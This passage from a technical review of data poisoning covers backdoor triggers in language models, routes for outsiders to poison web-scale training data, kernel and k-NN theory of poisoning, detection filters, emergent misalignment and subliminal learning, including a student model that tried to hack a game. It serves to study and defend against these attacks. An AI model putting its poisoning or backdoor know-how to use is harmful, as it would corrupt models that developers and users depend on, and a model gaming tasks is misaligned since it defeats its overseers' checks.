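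Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They fine-tuned one on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. These examples had no effect on their own. When 100,000 similar clean examples without the name were added, the model answered prompts containing it in German 72% of the time. With 20 times as much poison and no clean data, it did so at most 4% of the time, although a different model did learn the behaviour from a large amount of poison alone. Even with plenty of clean examples, the attack worked only above a minimum number of poisoned ones.

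So neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is always enough to predict whether a backdoor will work. The effect also depends on which clean examples the model sees, and someone who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could wrongly conclude it is harmless.

### General damage is a different problem

The evidence that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, regardless of model or dataset size, comes mainly from backdoor attacks. An indiscriminate attack has to make the model worse on ordinary text, where all the clean data counteracts the poison.

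Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by corrupting a share ε of the pretraining tokens and comparing each model with a clean one of the same design. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

where both C and the exponent a were larger for larger models. Taken literally, this means that larger models suffer more when there is a lot of poison, but that their damage also shrinks faster as the share falls.

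They also prove that the exponent a should normally be 2 if the training loss changes smoothly with the poison and the clean model sits at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. This is because the poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a bowl the loss rises with the square of the distance. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, so at least one of these assumptions must fail for real language models. The experiments don't compare the same number of poisoned tokens in datasets of different sizes, so they don't settle whether damage depends on the share of poisoned tokens or their number. If it depends on the share, an attacker has to add poison in proportion to the dataset's size.

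### Who might poison public data?

The 250-document result has little practical interest unless outsiders can get documents into a training set. Carlini and colleagues argued that they can in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, first released in 2023. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address can change what later users download from it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), this kind of attack could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, for about $60. Souly and colleagues also cite Carlini and colleagues' estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens taken from Wikipedia.

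Graf and colleagues found public comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that many training datasets draw on. They then simulated adding poisoned comments, without posting any on real websites, and processed the pages as a developer would. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that poison aimed at a random page reaches the training data. That share amounts to more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the dataset whose filters they used. Other developers' filters may remove more.

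In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The organisers promise a practically endless supply of poison, but Landymore reports no measurement of its effect on any model. They seem to want general damage rather than a backdoor, so we can infer little about their chances of success from the 250-document result.

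Other reports show that false or manipulative text reaches AI systems, but not that it changed a model in training. An audit described in DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from two propaganda operations, Pravda and Glassbridge, in Common Crawl, along with what it calls "further signs of LLM ingestion". Developers may filter out such material before training.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and says that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a false page even if no model was trained on it.

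The same goes for a story in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A writer published a page about an invented hot-dog-eating championship for tech journalists, ranking himself first, and chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is almost certainly too fast for pretraining, so the chatbots probably found his page through live search.

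## Does a very wide and deep network become a nearest-neighbour classifier?

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) proved in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* that some networks become 1-NN classifiers as their width and depth approach infinity, a limit that no real network reaches. Whether a network does so depends on its activation function, the simple non-linear function it applies to each number in a layer. With other activations, the network classifies by a majority vote over the whole training set or by a vote weighted by distance. Poison affects these classifiers very differently, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the k-NN results apply to deep networks.

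### Training as a kernel method

A kernel scores the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel method labels a new input according to its similarity to each training example. To see what this has to do with networks, consider how training on one example changes the output for another. Let f(x) be the network's output for x, and let the gradient ∇f(x) list how much that output would change with each weight. A small training step on x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′), so it changes the output for x roughly in proportion to

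K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If K is large for two photographs, a training step towards labelling one "dog" also pushes the network's output for the other towards "dog". If K is zero, the step doesn't change the output for the other photograph.

In an ordinary network the gradients change as the weights do, so the kernel K keeps changing during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that as the layers become infinitely wide, K stays constant throughout training and doesn't depend on the random starting weights. Each neuron barely changes, but there are so many that together they can still fit the data.

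With a constant kernel, one can write down what the trained network will predict without training it. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and training minimises the squared error until the network fits every example. Averaged over the random starting weights, the output is

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_n K(x, x_n), where a = K_n⁻¹y.

Here y is the list of labels, K_n is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted label.

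The inverse K_n⁻¹ corrects for overlap between training examples. Suppose an input has a similarity of 0.5 to each of two examples labelled +1, and every example has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the two examples have zero similarity to each other, f(x) is 1. If they are near copies, with a similarity of 0.9, f(x) is 0.53, barely more than the 0.5 that either would give alone. An attacker who adds ten near copies of a poisoned image therefore gains less from them than against k-NN, where each copy gets a full vote.

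The formula is exact only at infinite width, but *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) found that the underlying approximation also closely matched networks of practical size. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error, and the theory for that case is still developing. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the theory to cross-entropy training with a penalty on the weights.

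### Adding depth

Radhakrishnan and colleagues take the width to infinity first, then the number of layers. The result depends on two averages of the activation function φ,

A = E[φ(z)] and A′ = E[φ′(z)],

where z is a random number from the standard normal distribution and φ′ is the slope of φ.

| Condition | Example of φ(x) | Classifier in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 and A′ = 0 | (x² − 1)/√2 | 1-NN |
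| A = 0 and A′ ≠ 0 | (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12 | Singular kernel: every example votes, with a weight of roughly 1/distance^α (α = 2 here) |
| A ≠ 0 | max(x, 0), called ReLU | Majority vote over the whole training set |

"Singular" means that the weight grows without limit as the distance shrinks to zero. ReLU, one of the most common activations, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average A is about 0.4 and it gives the majority vote. (The bottom row has a gap. If E[φ′(z)²] is exactly 1 after rescaling φ so that E[φ(z)²] = 1, Radhakrishnan and colleagues confirm the majority vote only for activations that others had already analysed, including ReLU.)

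We can see where these classifiers come from by following two inputs through the layers. The theorem assumes that all inputs have length 1 and no negative coordinates, so the cosine of the angle between two inputs, which measures their similarity, is between 0 and 1.

With the activation in the top row, each layer squares this similarity. Suppose one training example has a similarity of 0.9 to the test input and another has 0.8. After five layers, these become 0.9³² and 0.8³², so the closer example counts 43 times as much. A few dozen examples at 0.8 might still outweigh it. After ten layers, it counts more than 10⁵² times as much, and no realistic number of examples at 0.8 could outweigh it.

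With the cubic activation, each layer turns a similarity s into (s³ + s)/2. If two inputs are nearly identical, this roughly doubles the gap between s and 1. Once s is small, each further layer roughly halves it. A pair that starts with half the gap takes one more layer to drift apart, goes through one fewer halving, and ends up with twice the weight. The gap is half the squared distance between the inputs, so the weight is roughly proportional to 1/distance². In general,

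α = −2 log(A′²) / log(E[φ′(z)²]),

again with φ rescaled so that E[φ(z)²] = 1. The cubic has A′² = 1/2 and E[φ′(z)²] = 2, which gives α = 2. The exact weight is R/distance^α, where R also depends on the distance but stays bounded, and stays above some positive number when the inputs are close.

As a ReLU network gets deeper, the kernel between any two different inputs approaches a quarter of the kernel between an input and itself. Every training example therefore ends up equally similar to a new input and has the same weight in the prediction.

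Where A = 0, the network's outputs shrink towards zero as layers are added. Such a network can still classify, because a classifier needs only the sign of the output, but researchers had dismissed these networks because they are useless for predicting quantities. The similarities between different training examples also vanish, so the correction for overlap disappears and near copies count in full again. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) adapts the argument to networks that train with a substitute for the activation's slope, and derives a similar distance-weighted vote.

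### What each limit would mean for an attacker

Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't discuss poisoning, so the consequences in this part are a derivation from their theorem and not a result of theirs.

If the network becomes a 1-NN classifier, it is as vulnerable to poisoning as any other. A single wrongly labelled example changes the prediction for any test input that is closer to it than to every clean example, and predictions for other inputs stay the same.

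The majority vote is k-NN with k equal to the size of the training set, so the position of the poison doesn't matter. Suppose the training set has 5,100 dogs and 4,900 cats. The network then labels every new image "dog". An attacker can change all of these predictions to "cat" by adding 201 examples labelled "cat", even if the examples are pure noise, or by relabelling 101 dogs as cats. A clean-label attack that only alters pixels has no effect. This classifier can tolerate a lot of poison if one label has a large lead, but it is useless because it gives every image the same label.

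Under the singular kernel, an attacker can outweigh the clean examples with a few poisoned examples close to the test input or with many farther away. If α = 2 and R is treated as constant, 100 clean examples at distance 1 from the test input have a combined weight of 100. One poisoned example at distance 0.1 also has a weight of 1/0.1² = 100, so a single poisoned example closer than that outweighs all the clean ones. The greatest possible distance between two inputs in this setting is √2, where each example has a weight of 1/2, so 201 poisoned examples are enough even at that distance.

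A larger α makes closeness matter much more. To outweigh those 100 clean examples, one poisoned example must be closer than 100^(−1/α), which is 0.1 for α = 2, 0.63 for α = 10 and 0.955 for α = 100. Poisoned examples at the greatest distance have so little weight that, with α = 100, the attacker would need more than 10¹⁷ of them.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that if α equals d, the dimension of the data, the classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible as the training set grows. When d is large, a single poisoned example slightly closer to the test input than the clean ones can therefore decide the prediction in networks that meet this condition. This comparison is simplified, since real clean examples lie at many different distances.

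### Random mistakes are easier to survive

*Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) studies a vote in which each training point has weight 1/distance^α and each training label is wrong with probability p. In d dimensions, the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour grows roughly like i^(1/d), so that neighbour's weight falls roughly like i^(−α/d).

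If α is twice d, the weights of the examples, from nearest to farthest, are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The nearest example decides the prediction, because all the others together have about 0.64 times its weight. If α is half of d, the weights fall so slowly that the nearest 100 examples out of a million have less than 1% of the total weight.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that the classifier behaves much like k-NN with a fixed k when α is greater than d. Wrong labels cause errors only near the examples that carry them, and the error rate is at most about proportional to p, up to logarithmic factors. When α is less than d, distant examples can outweigh nearby ones, and for some data the error rate stays above a fixed level however small p is. When α = d, an older theorem shows that the effect of the wrong labels vanishes as the training set grows, even if nearly half the labels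 are wrong.

The theorem is about random label errors, so it does not establish protection against deliberate label flipping. At α = d, one inserted example can still overturn a prediction if it is close enough to the test input, because its weight has no upper limit. An attacker who can only flip labels can flip those of the training examples nearest the target, a pattern that random errors would rarely produce.

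### How far the theorem reaches

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove their result for fully connected networks without biases (the constants that most networks add in each layer), with two labels, and with inputs on the positive part of a sphere. Images meet the last condition if each is scaled to length 1, since pixel values aren't negative. Infinite width and depth are much bigger assumptions. The researchers leave open whether finite networks can reach the same optimal error rate, and they cite work showing that the singular-kernel classifier approaches that rate only slowly as training data accumulate.

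The simplest reason not to apply the infinite-depth limit to real networks comes from ReLU networks. In that limit, a ReLU network takes a majority vote over the training set, which gives every photograph the same label. Real ReLU networks classify photographs well, so they aren't close to the limit.

The hardness result for k-NN doesn't automatically carry over either, even to networks that become 1-NN. The NP-hardness proof of Vartanian and colleagues places its points freely in space, with balls on all sides of the origin. The theorem showing that some networks become 1-NN allows points only on part of a sphere, so the proof would need a new construction there, or a way to move the old one there without changing which balls overlap. For networks that become a majority vote, finding the best attack is easy because the attacker only has to count labels, so no hardness result could cover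 every network in this limit.

The limit also cannot reproduce the effect that Clarke and colleagues measured, in which adding clean examples strengthened the poison. All three limiting classifiers are votes, so the effect is impossible in them for the same reason as in rNN. It can occur in a kernel method of finite depth, because fitting the added examples changes the weights on the old ones.

### Poison computed on a kernel

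Kernel theory can still be useful for networks of ordinary size. One way to test this is to design poison for an infinitely wide network and train a real one on it. Yuan and Wu (2021) did this in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* with an indiscriminate, clean-label attack called NTGA, which they present as a way to protect data. The owner of an image collection adds perturbations faint enough that people can still enjoy the pictures, but anyone who trains a network on them without permission gets a bad model.

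The constant kernel gives the attacker a formula for the outcome of training. After training for a time t at learning rate η, the average output of the infinitely wide network is

f_t(x) = K(x, X) K_n⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηK_n t)) y,

where K(x, X) lists the similarities between x and the training examples, and I is the identity matrix. As t grows, the exponential vanishes and the formula becomes the one for a fully trained network. NTGA adjusts all the training images together to make f_t wrong on held-out images, without simulating any training steps.

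Yuan and Wu then trained finite networks on the poisoned images. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for poison they computed from an infinitely wide convolutional network. They tried five finite values of t, and the third column shows the most damaging one for each target.

| Network trained on the poison | Clean data | Best finite t | Infinite t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 49.6% | 25.2% | 33.5% |
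| Small convolutional | 78.1% | 40.5% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.9% | 33.3% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.7% | 37.8% | 83.2% |

ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 differ from the infinite network in almost every respect, including their design, loss function and data augmentation, so it is impressive that the poison transfers to them. The damage is far greater than the 13.7-point drop that Gradient Canceling caused in ResNet-18's accuracy with 3% poison, but NTGA altered every training image. When Yuan and Wu poisoned only part of CIFAR-10, accuracy didn't fall much, because the networks could learn from the remaining clean images. The attack was also weaker on a two-class subset of ImageNet, where it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 99.8% to 76.4% at best.

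The last column matters most for the three-way theorem, which assumes that training runs to the end. Poison designed for that case was the least effective on all four networks. Yuan and Wu attribute this to early stopping, the common practice of ending training once accuracy on held-out data stops improving. In their calculations for an infinitely wide, fully connected network, the poison for infinite t became the most damaging only after about a million steps, long after real training had stopped. A formula for the end of training can therefore be correct without describing the networks people use in practice.

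### The 2026 review

Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, reviewed later work on NTGA and ran their own tests. They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by NTGA. Its test accuracy was 55.3%. Five of the seven other attacks they tested reduced accuracy further. The strongest, which makes the training images look as if there were nothing left to learn from them, reduced accuracy to 30.8%. Deep Confuse, an older attack, reduced accuracy to 40.2%, although NTGA had beaten Deep Confuse on ResNet-18 in the original NTGA study.

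NTGA's protection is also easy to undo with standard tools. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered at each step to fool it, brought a VGG19 network to 83.4% accuracy, compared with around 85% on clean data. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also report that JPEG compression or conversion to greyscale weakens the protection. They cite an experiment by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues in which a linear transformation of the images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 40.8% to 82.2%.

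The review also suggests a reason for NTGA's success that has little to do with kernels. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted a linear classifier to the CIFAR-10 training images. It classified 48.0% of the clean images correctly, but 99.8% of those perturbed by NTGA. The perturbations evidently contain a simple pattern for each class, and a network can learn that pattern instead of what the objects look like. The network then fails on clean test images because they lack the pattern.

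If so, any method that adds easy patterns should work, with or without a kernel. Yu and colleagues tested this with synthetic patterns, which did more damage than NTGA in the review's comparison, reducing accuracy to 47.3%. Easy patterns don't fully explain attacks of this kind, because another attack did almost as much damage as NTGA without making the images any easier for a linear classifier. NTGA still shows that one can compute effective poison from the NTK, but it doesn't show that real networks behave like the kernel.

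### When the network learns its own features

When the kernel is constant, the network's inner features hardly change during training, which researchers call lazy training. Whether the kernel is constant also depends on how one scales the weights. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) points out that the kernel becomes constant under a special scaling, and that under the scaling people typically use, the starting kernel grows without limit as the network gets wider.

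Real networks learn features during training. A network that starts with random edge and colour detectors can end up with features that respond to ears or wheels, and two photographs that were far apart in feature space may end up close together. According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025), state-of-the-art networks work in this feature-learning, or "rich", regime and often outperform the kernels they start with.

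With a different scaling, even infinitely wide networks can learn features that keep changing during training. Lauditi and colleagues show that some of these networks still become kernel methods if training includes weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) or a suitable amount of random noise. The prediction is again a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, but the kernel now depends on the training set.

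They checked this on a two-layer network with 5,000 neurons, trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The adapted kernel predicted the network's outputs well when they trained with weight decay, but without it the trained network was not a kernel predictor of this form. On benchmark datasets, the adapted kernels had a lower test loss than the lazy kernels.

When the kernel adapts during training, the attacker's examples help to determine it. A poisoned image can change the weights on the other examples even if the kernel is fixed, but with an adaptive kernel it can also change how similar two clean images are, and so which clean examples count most for a given input. A simple form of this adaptation defeated the single-image attack of Shafahi and colleagues when all the layers were trained.

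A defender who wants to use the k-NN certificate on such a network has the same problem. The certificate counts votes among neighbours, and it relies on the attacker being unable to change the distances between examples except by altering the examples themselves. This condition fails when the poisoned data also train the features. It holds for distances computed from raw pixels, a trusted encoder or the NTK of an infinitely wide lazy network, which is why some certificates for networks build on the NTK.

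## Does poison in a trained network affect only inputs close to it?

Some poisoned examples change a deep network's output only for inputs that resemble them, but a backdoor or a narrow set of fine-tuning examples can change the output for inputs that look nothing like the poison. Whether such effects are local depends on whether one measures distance between the raw inputs or in the network's feature space. The designer of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier chooses the distance measure beforehand, while a network learns its feature space during training, partly from the poison.

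### Single images and the predictions they change

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much single training images affect single test images. They define the influence of training image i on test image j as

P(correct on j after training with i) − P(correct on j after training without i).

An influence of 0.15 means that including i in the training data raises the chance of a correct answer on j by 15 percentage points. They estimated influence by training thousands of networks on random samples of 70% of the data and comparing the networks that had seen an image with those that hadn't, because retraining without each image in turn would take millions of runs.

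They then looked for pairs of images with the same label and an influence of at least 0.15. They counted only training images that the networks had memorised, meaning that including the image in training raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 25 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in those pairs | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|
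| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33%) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

In most pairs, the images looked very similar. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of photographs.

To see whether these training images mattered for anything else, Feldman and Zhang removed all of them from CIFAR-100 and retrained. Accuracy on the 888 paired test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The drop on the other 9,112, calculated from their figures, was only about 0.2 points. We would expect much the same from k-NN. However, nobody had designed these images to do damage, and Feldman and Zhang judged similarity by eye, without fixing a distance in advance.

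Targeted poison can also have little effect beyond its target. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 by gradient matching, accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Finding poison by its neighbours

If poison has to be close to its target, a defender may be able to find it by looking at its neighbours. Peri, Gupta and colleagues used this idea to build a filter in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training example, the filter finds the k nearest other examples in feature space and drops the example if its label isn't the most common among them. Suppose an attacker wants a network to call a certain frog a ship, and alters five pictures of ships so that they surround the frog in feature space. The filter drops the altered pictures because they are labelled "ship" and most of their neighbours are labelled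 "frog".

This filter should work if k is more than twice the number of poisoned examples, because they then can't form a majority in any neighbourhood. The k-NN certificate relies on similar arithmetic. In 2019, Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against attacks that succeeded without it. It removed 799 of 800 poisoned images from feature collision and all 510 from the Convex Polytope attack, and every attack then failed. It also removed 0.6% of the clean images in the first test and 4.3% in the second.

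In both tests, distances in feature space identified the poison before the network had trained on it. This is better evidence of locality than distances measured after training. But both attacks work by placing poison around the target in feature space, so the filter should work best against them.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues tried the filter on a stronger attack of the same kind in *Bullseye Polytope* (2020). These were the attack's success rates:

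| k used by the filter | Five poisoned images | Ten poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 57.75% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 49.25% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 31.25% |
| 10 | 0% | 26.5% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.25% |

The attack stopped working at about the point where k reached twice the number of poisoned images, as the arithmetic predicts.

An attacker who expects the filter could add more poison around the existing poison, so that each poisoned image has neighbours with its own label. Aghakhani and colleagues mention this attack but assume their attacker doesn't know about the filter, and Peri and colleagues didn't test it either. This attack could take a lot of poison, because Peri and colleagues recommend a k of one to two times the number of examples per class. With 50 images per class, each poisoned image would need roughly 25 neighbours with its own label, or half a class.

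Such a cluster might also be easy to detect. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attack that places its poisoned examples close together and works mainly on linear models. A filter that flags examples unusually close to their neighbours identified the poison perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Poison that isn't near its target

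An attacker can probably get past the filter more easily by keeping poison away from the target. Gradient matching already does this, though for other reasons. Its poisoned images resemble clean ones in feature space, so when Geiping and colleagues removed 500 apparent outliers, they caught 248 poisoned images, compared with 200 for random removal. They didn't test the k-NN filter, but it would have little basis for detecting poisoned images if most of them sit among clean images of their own class.

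They also tried the Bullseye objective on networks trained from scratch, where it succeeded 78.75% of the time on a six-layer network but only 3.75% of the time on ResNet-18. They allowed larger pixel changes for the smaller network, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, it suggests that closeness in one network's feature space doesn't reliably predict what a deeper network will learn from the same images.

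One could instead measure distance between gradients. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) reports that effective poison moves away from its own class and becomes isolated in gradient space. Dropping examples from sparse regions of that space during training made the gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope attacks much less successful.

But the claim that poison acts locally in gradient space is close to true by definition, because a small training step on one example can affect only inputs whose gradients overlap with its own. Outside the infinite-width limit, these overlaps keep changing during training, so their initial values may poorly predict the poison's final effect.

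### Triggers and near-copies

Backdoors affect inputs far from the poisoned images in pixel space. A three-by-three patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. If an attacker puts this patch on some pictures of trucks and labels them "aeroplane", a patched frog is still about as far from those trucks as it was without the patch. The patch would have little effect on a k-NN classifier that compares pixels, but a network can learn to associate it with "aeroplane" and misclassify patched frogs, ships and dogs.

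Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, argues that the poison and the triggered input are near-copies of each other in feature space. He starts with a kernel method as a model of a wide network. Suppose an attacker adds m copies of an example ζ with label y. If they outweigh the clean data near a test input x₀, they change the output there by

Δf(x₀) = k(x₀, ζ) · y · m / (c + k(ζ, ζ) · m),

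where k is the kernel and c is larger when training puts less weight on fitting every label exactly. For the kernel

k(x₀, ζ) = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

r is the distance between x₀ and ζ, and ℓ is a length scale that sets how quickly similarity fades. At r = ℓ the poison has 61% of the effect it has at distance zero, and at r = 3ℓ it has about 1%. Adding copies doesn't extend this reach, because the last factor in the first formula levels off as m grows.

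Granziol's model also predicts that some poison will be hard to detect. One can look for backdoors by checking how sharply a network's loss responds to small changes in the input. In the model, the poison's contribution to this response is proportional to r², so it vanishes as the poison approaches the triggered input, while the poison's effect on the prediction stays strong.

Granziol checked the near-copy assumption on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned. Adding the trigger to images from the nine other classes reduced the distance between each class's average features and those of the attacker's chosen class from 5.1–6.2 units to 1.1–1.8. But in a two-dimensional plot of pixel space, triggered images were indistinguishable from clean images of their own class.

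He also tested a defence that penalises sensitivity to the input, which in the kernel model acts like a larger ℓ. With 2% poison, a tenfold increase in the penalty cut the attack's success rate from 82.1% to 6.6%, and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. Training five times as long with the stronger penalty raised accuracy to 79.1%, but the attack then succeeded 70.7% of the time.

### Narrow training, broad effects

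Training data can also affect a language model's answers to prompts that are unlike that data. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues took models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Poison can have a large effect on inputs that are not close to it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Bad financial advice could hardly have this effect in k-NN, because it would not normally be among the nearest neighbours of a prompt such as "I am bored".

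In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found the effect even with answers written by people. They took chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site and fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more.

Earlier work offers several explanations for why fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it generally misaligned. One is that fine-tuning shifts the model towards a "toxic" persona it learned in pretraining. Another is that fine-tuning partly undoes the safety training. Soligo and colleagues found that becoming generally misaligned is an easier and more stable solution for the model than becoming misaligned in one narrow area.

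Unlike in ordinary poisoning, the narrow examples in these experiments make up the whole fine-tuning set rather than a small share of it, so no example shows the model where the behaviour should stop. The effect might well be narrower if the set also included many normal answers to other questions, much as adding clean images made Clarke and colleagues' network rely on the trigger.

The effect also varies across questions, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model's state before fine-tuning predicts which questions will be most affected. They recorded the activations (the numbers in an inner layer) that each test question produced in the original model, then fitted a simple statistical model to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from these activations. It explained 20–50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. Because the fitting required the fine-tuned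 model's scores on other questions, this method couldn't have forecast the damage before fine-tuning.

Their other test comes closer to testing locality. For each test question, they measured how much its activations in the original model overlapped with those of the fine-tuning prompts, then checked whether fine-tuning shifted both sets of activations in similar directions. In a middle layer, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for an overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. Overlap measured before fine-tuning therefore helps predict how similar the shifts in activations will be, but these results don't show whether the answers became harmful.

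### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported subliminal learning, in which the training data seem unrelated to the behaviour they produce. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" on the rest. In the standard design, the student starts from the same base model as the teacher (*Mechanist*, 2026). The student may then answer "wolf" much more often when asked for its favourite animal.

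One proposed explanation is that the model's outputs are entangled, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the few places where the teacher's preference changed which number came next. When they excluded those numbers from training, the effect disappeared.

Nief and colleagues found that the preference depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question. They fine-tuned versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists under three prompts. The table shows how often each version mentioned wolves when asked about animals. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

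| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with "You are Qwen…" | Tested with "You are ChatGPT…" | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The preference carries over from numbers to animals, which look unrelated, but it is strong only when the test prompt matches the one used in fine-tuning. So the effect is fairly local, but in a way that someone inspecting the number lists would probably miss.

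Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. They call the effect an artefact because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. That conclusion now looks too strong, because *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer with all the weights training. In that study, the researchers shifted the teacher's activations directly instead of giving it a prompt.

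Other work extends the effect beyond favourite animals, and to new tasks and training signals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers picked up a backdoor and tried to hack a game in 58.3% of episodes. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through the training data in all eight new tasks tested. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that a trait can also pass through the scores a judge model gives during training, though not for every pair of traits.

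*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined preferences for 30 colours and found that transfer spreads within clusters of similar traits, which suggests some locality among the traits too. A student sometimes picks up a different trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait alone can miss the effect.

### Is everything local in the network's own space?

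One could argue that all these effects are local in the right feature space. A patched frog may be far from a patched truck in pixels but close to it in the network's features, because both images contain the same patch. Perhaps insecure code and a harmful answer to "I am bored" are also close together in a language model's feature space.

Distances measured after training are weak evidence for this claim, though it may be true. Granziol himself points to neural collapse, in which a network that fits its training data almost perfectly tends to gather the features of all examples with the same label around their average. This would happen to the poisoned examples regardless of how the attack worked. A network that classifies patched frogs as aeroplanes must also put their features on the aeroplane side of its last layer's boundary, so finding them near the aeroplanes shows little more than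 that the attack succeeded.

Someone who studies only a network's finished features can miss nearly all of its memorisation, as an experiment by Feldman and Zhang shows. They took the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and trained only a new last layer on random samples of the data. By their measure, 38 training images counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The features had already been fitted to the unusual images and placed them close to others of their class. Feldman and Zhang still found 457 pairs with high influence, but in most of them the two images didn't look alike.

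If we choose the space after seeing which inputs the poison affected, we can probably call any effect local. The k-NN theorems use distances to rule out attacks in advance, so they need a space chosen before the result is known.

### What would a predictive test look like?

Researchers would have to fix the space in which they compare inputs before the network trains on any poison. They could use the features of a network trained on clean data, or the overlaps between gradients at the start of training. They would also have to choose the distance measure and predict which inputs the poison will affect before looking at any results.

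They would then train many networks with and without the poison, as Feldman and Zhang did with ordinary training images, and measure how much each prediction changes. The test inputs should cover the whole range of distances from the poison and include triggered images and unrelated questions. If distant inputs change as often as close ones, the poison's effect is not local in that space.

The prediction should also beat simpler ones that don't use distance. Xu and colleagues found that images which clean networks learn late or inconsistently are often easier to poison. For subliminal learning, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changes in a trait are strongly related to how likely the model was to show it beforehand. We could use a distance that only picks out such inputs to find fragile predictions, but not to determine which poison could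 change them.

Finally, the test should include attacks designed to break it. A distance that works for feature collision may fail for gradient matching, and an attacker who knows which space the defender uses can look for poison that is far from the target in that space but still changes the target's predicted label.

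## Can a deep-learning system get the guarantee by majority vote?

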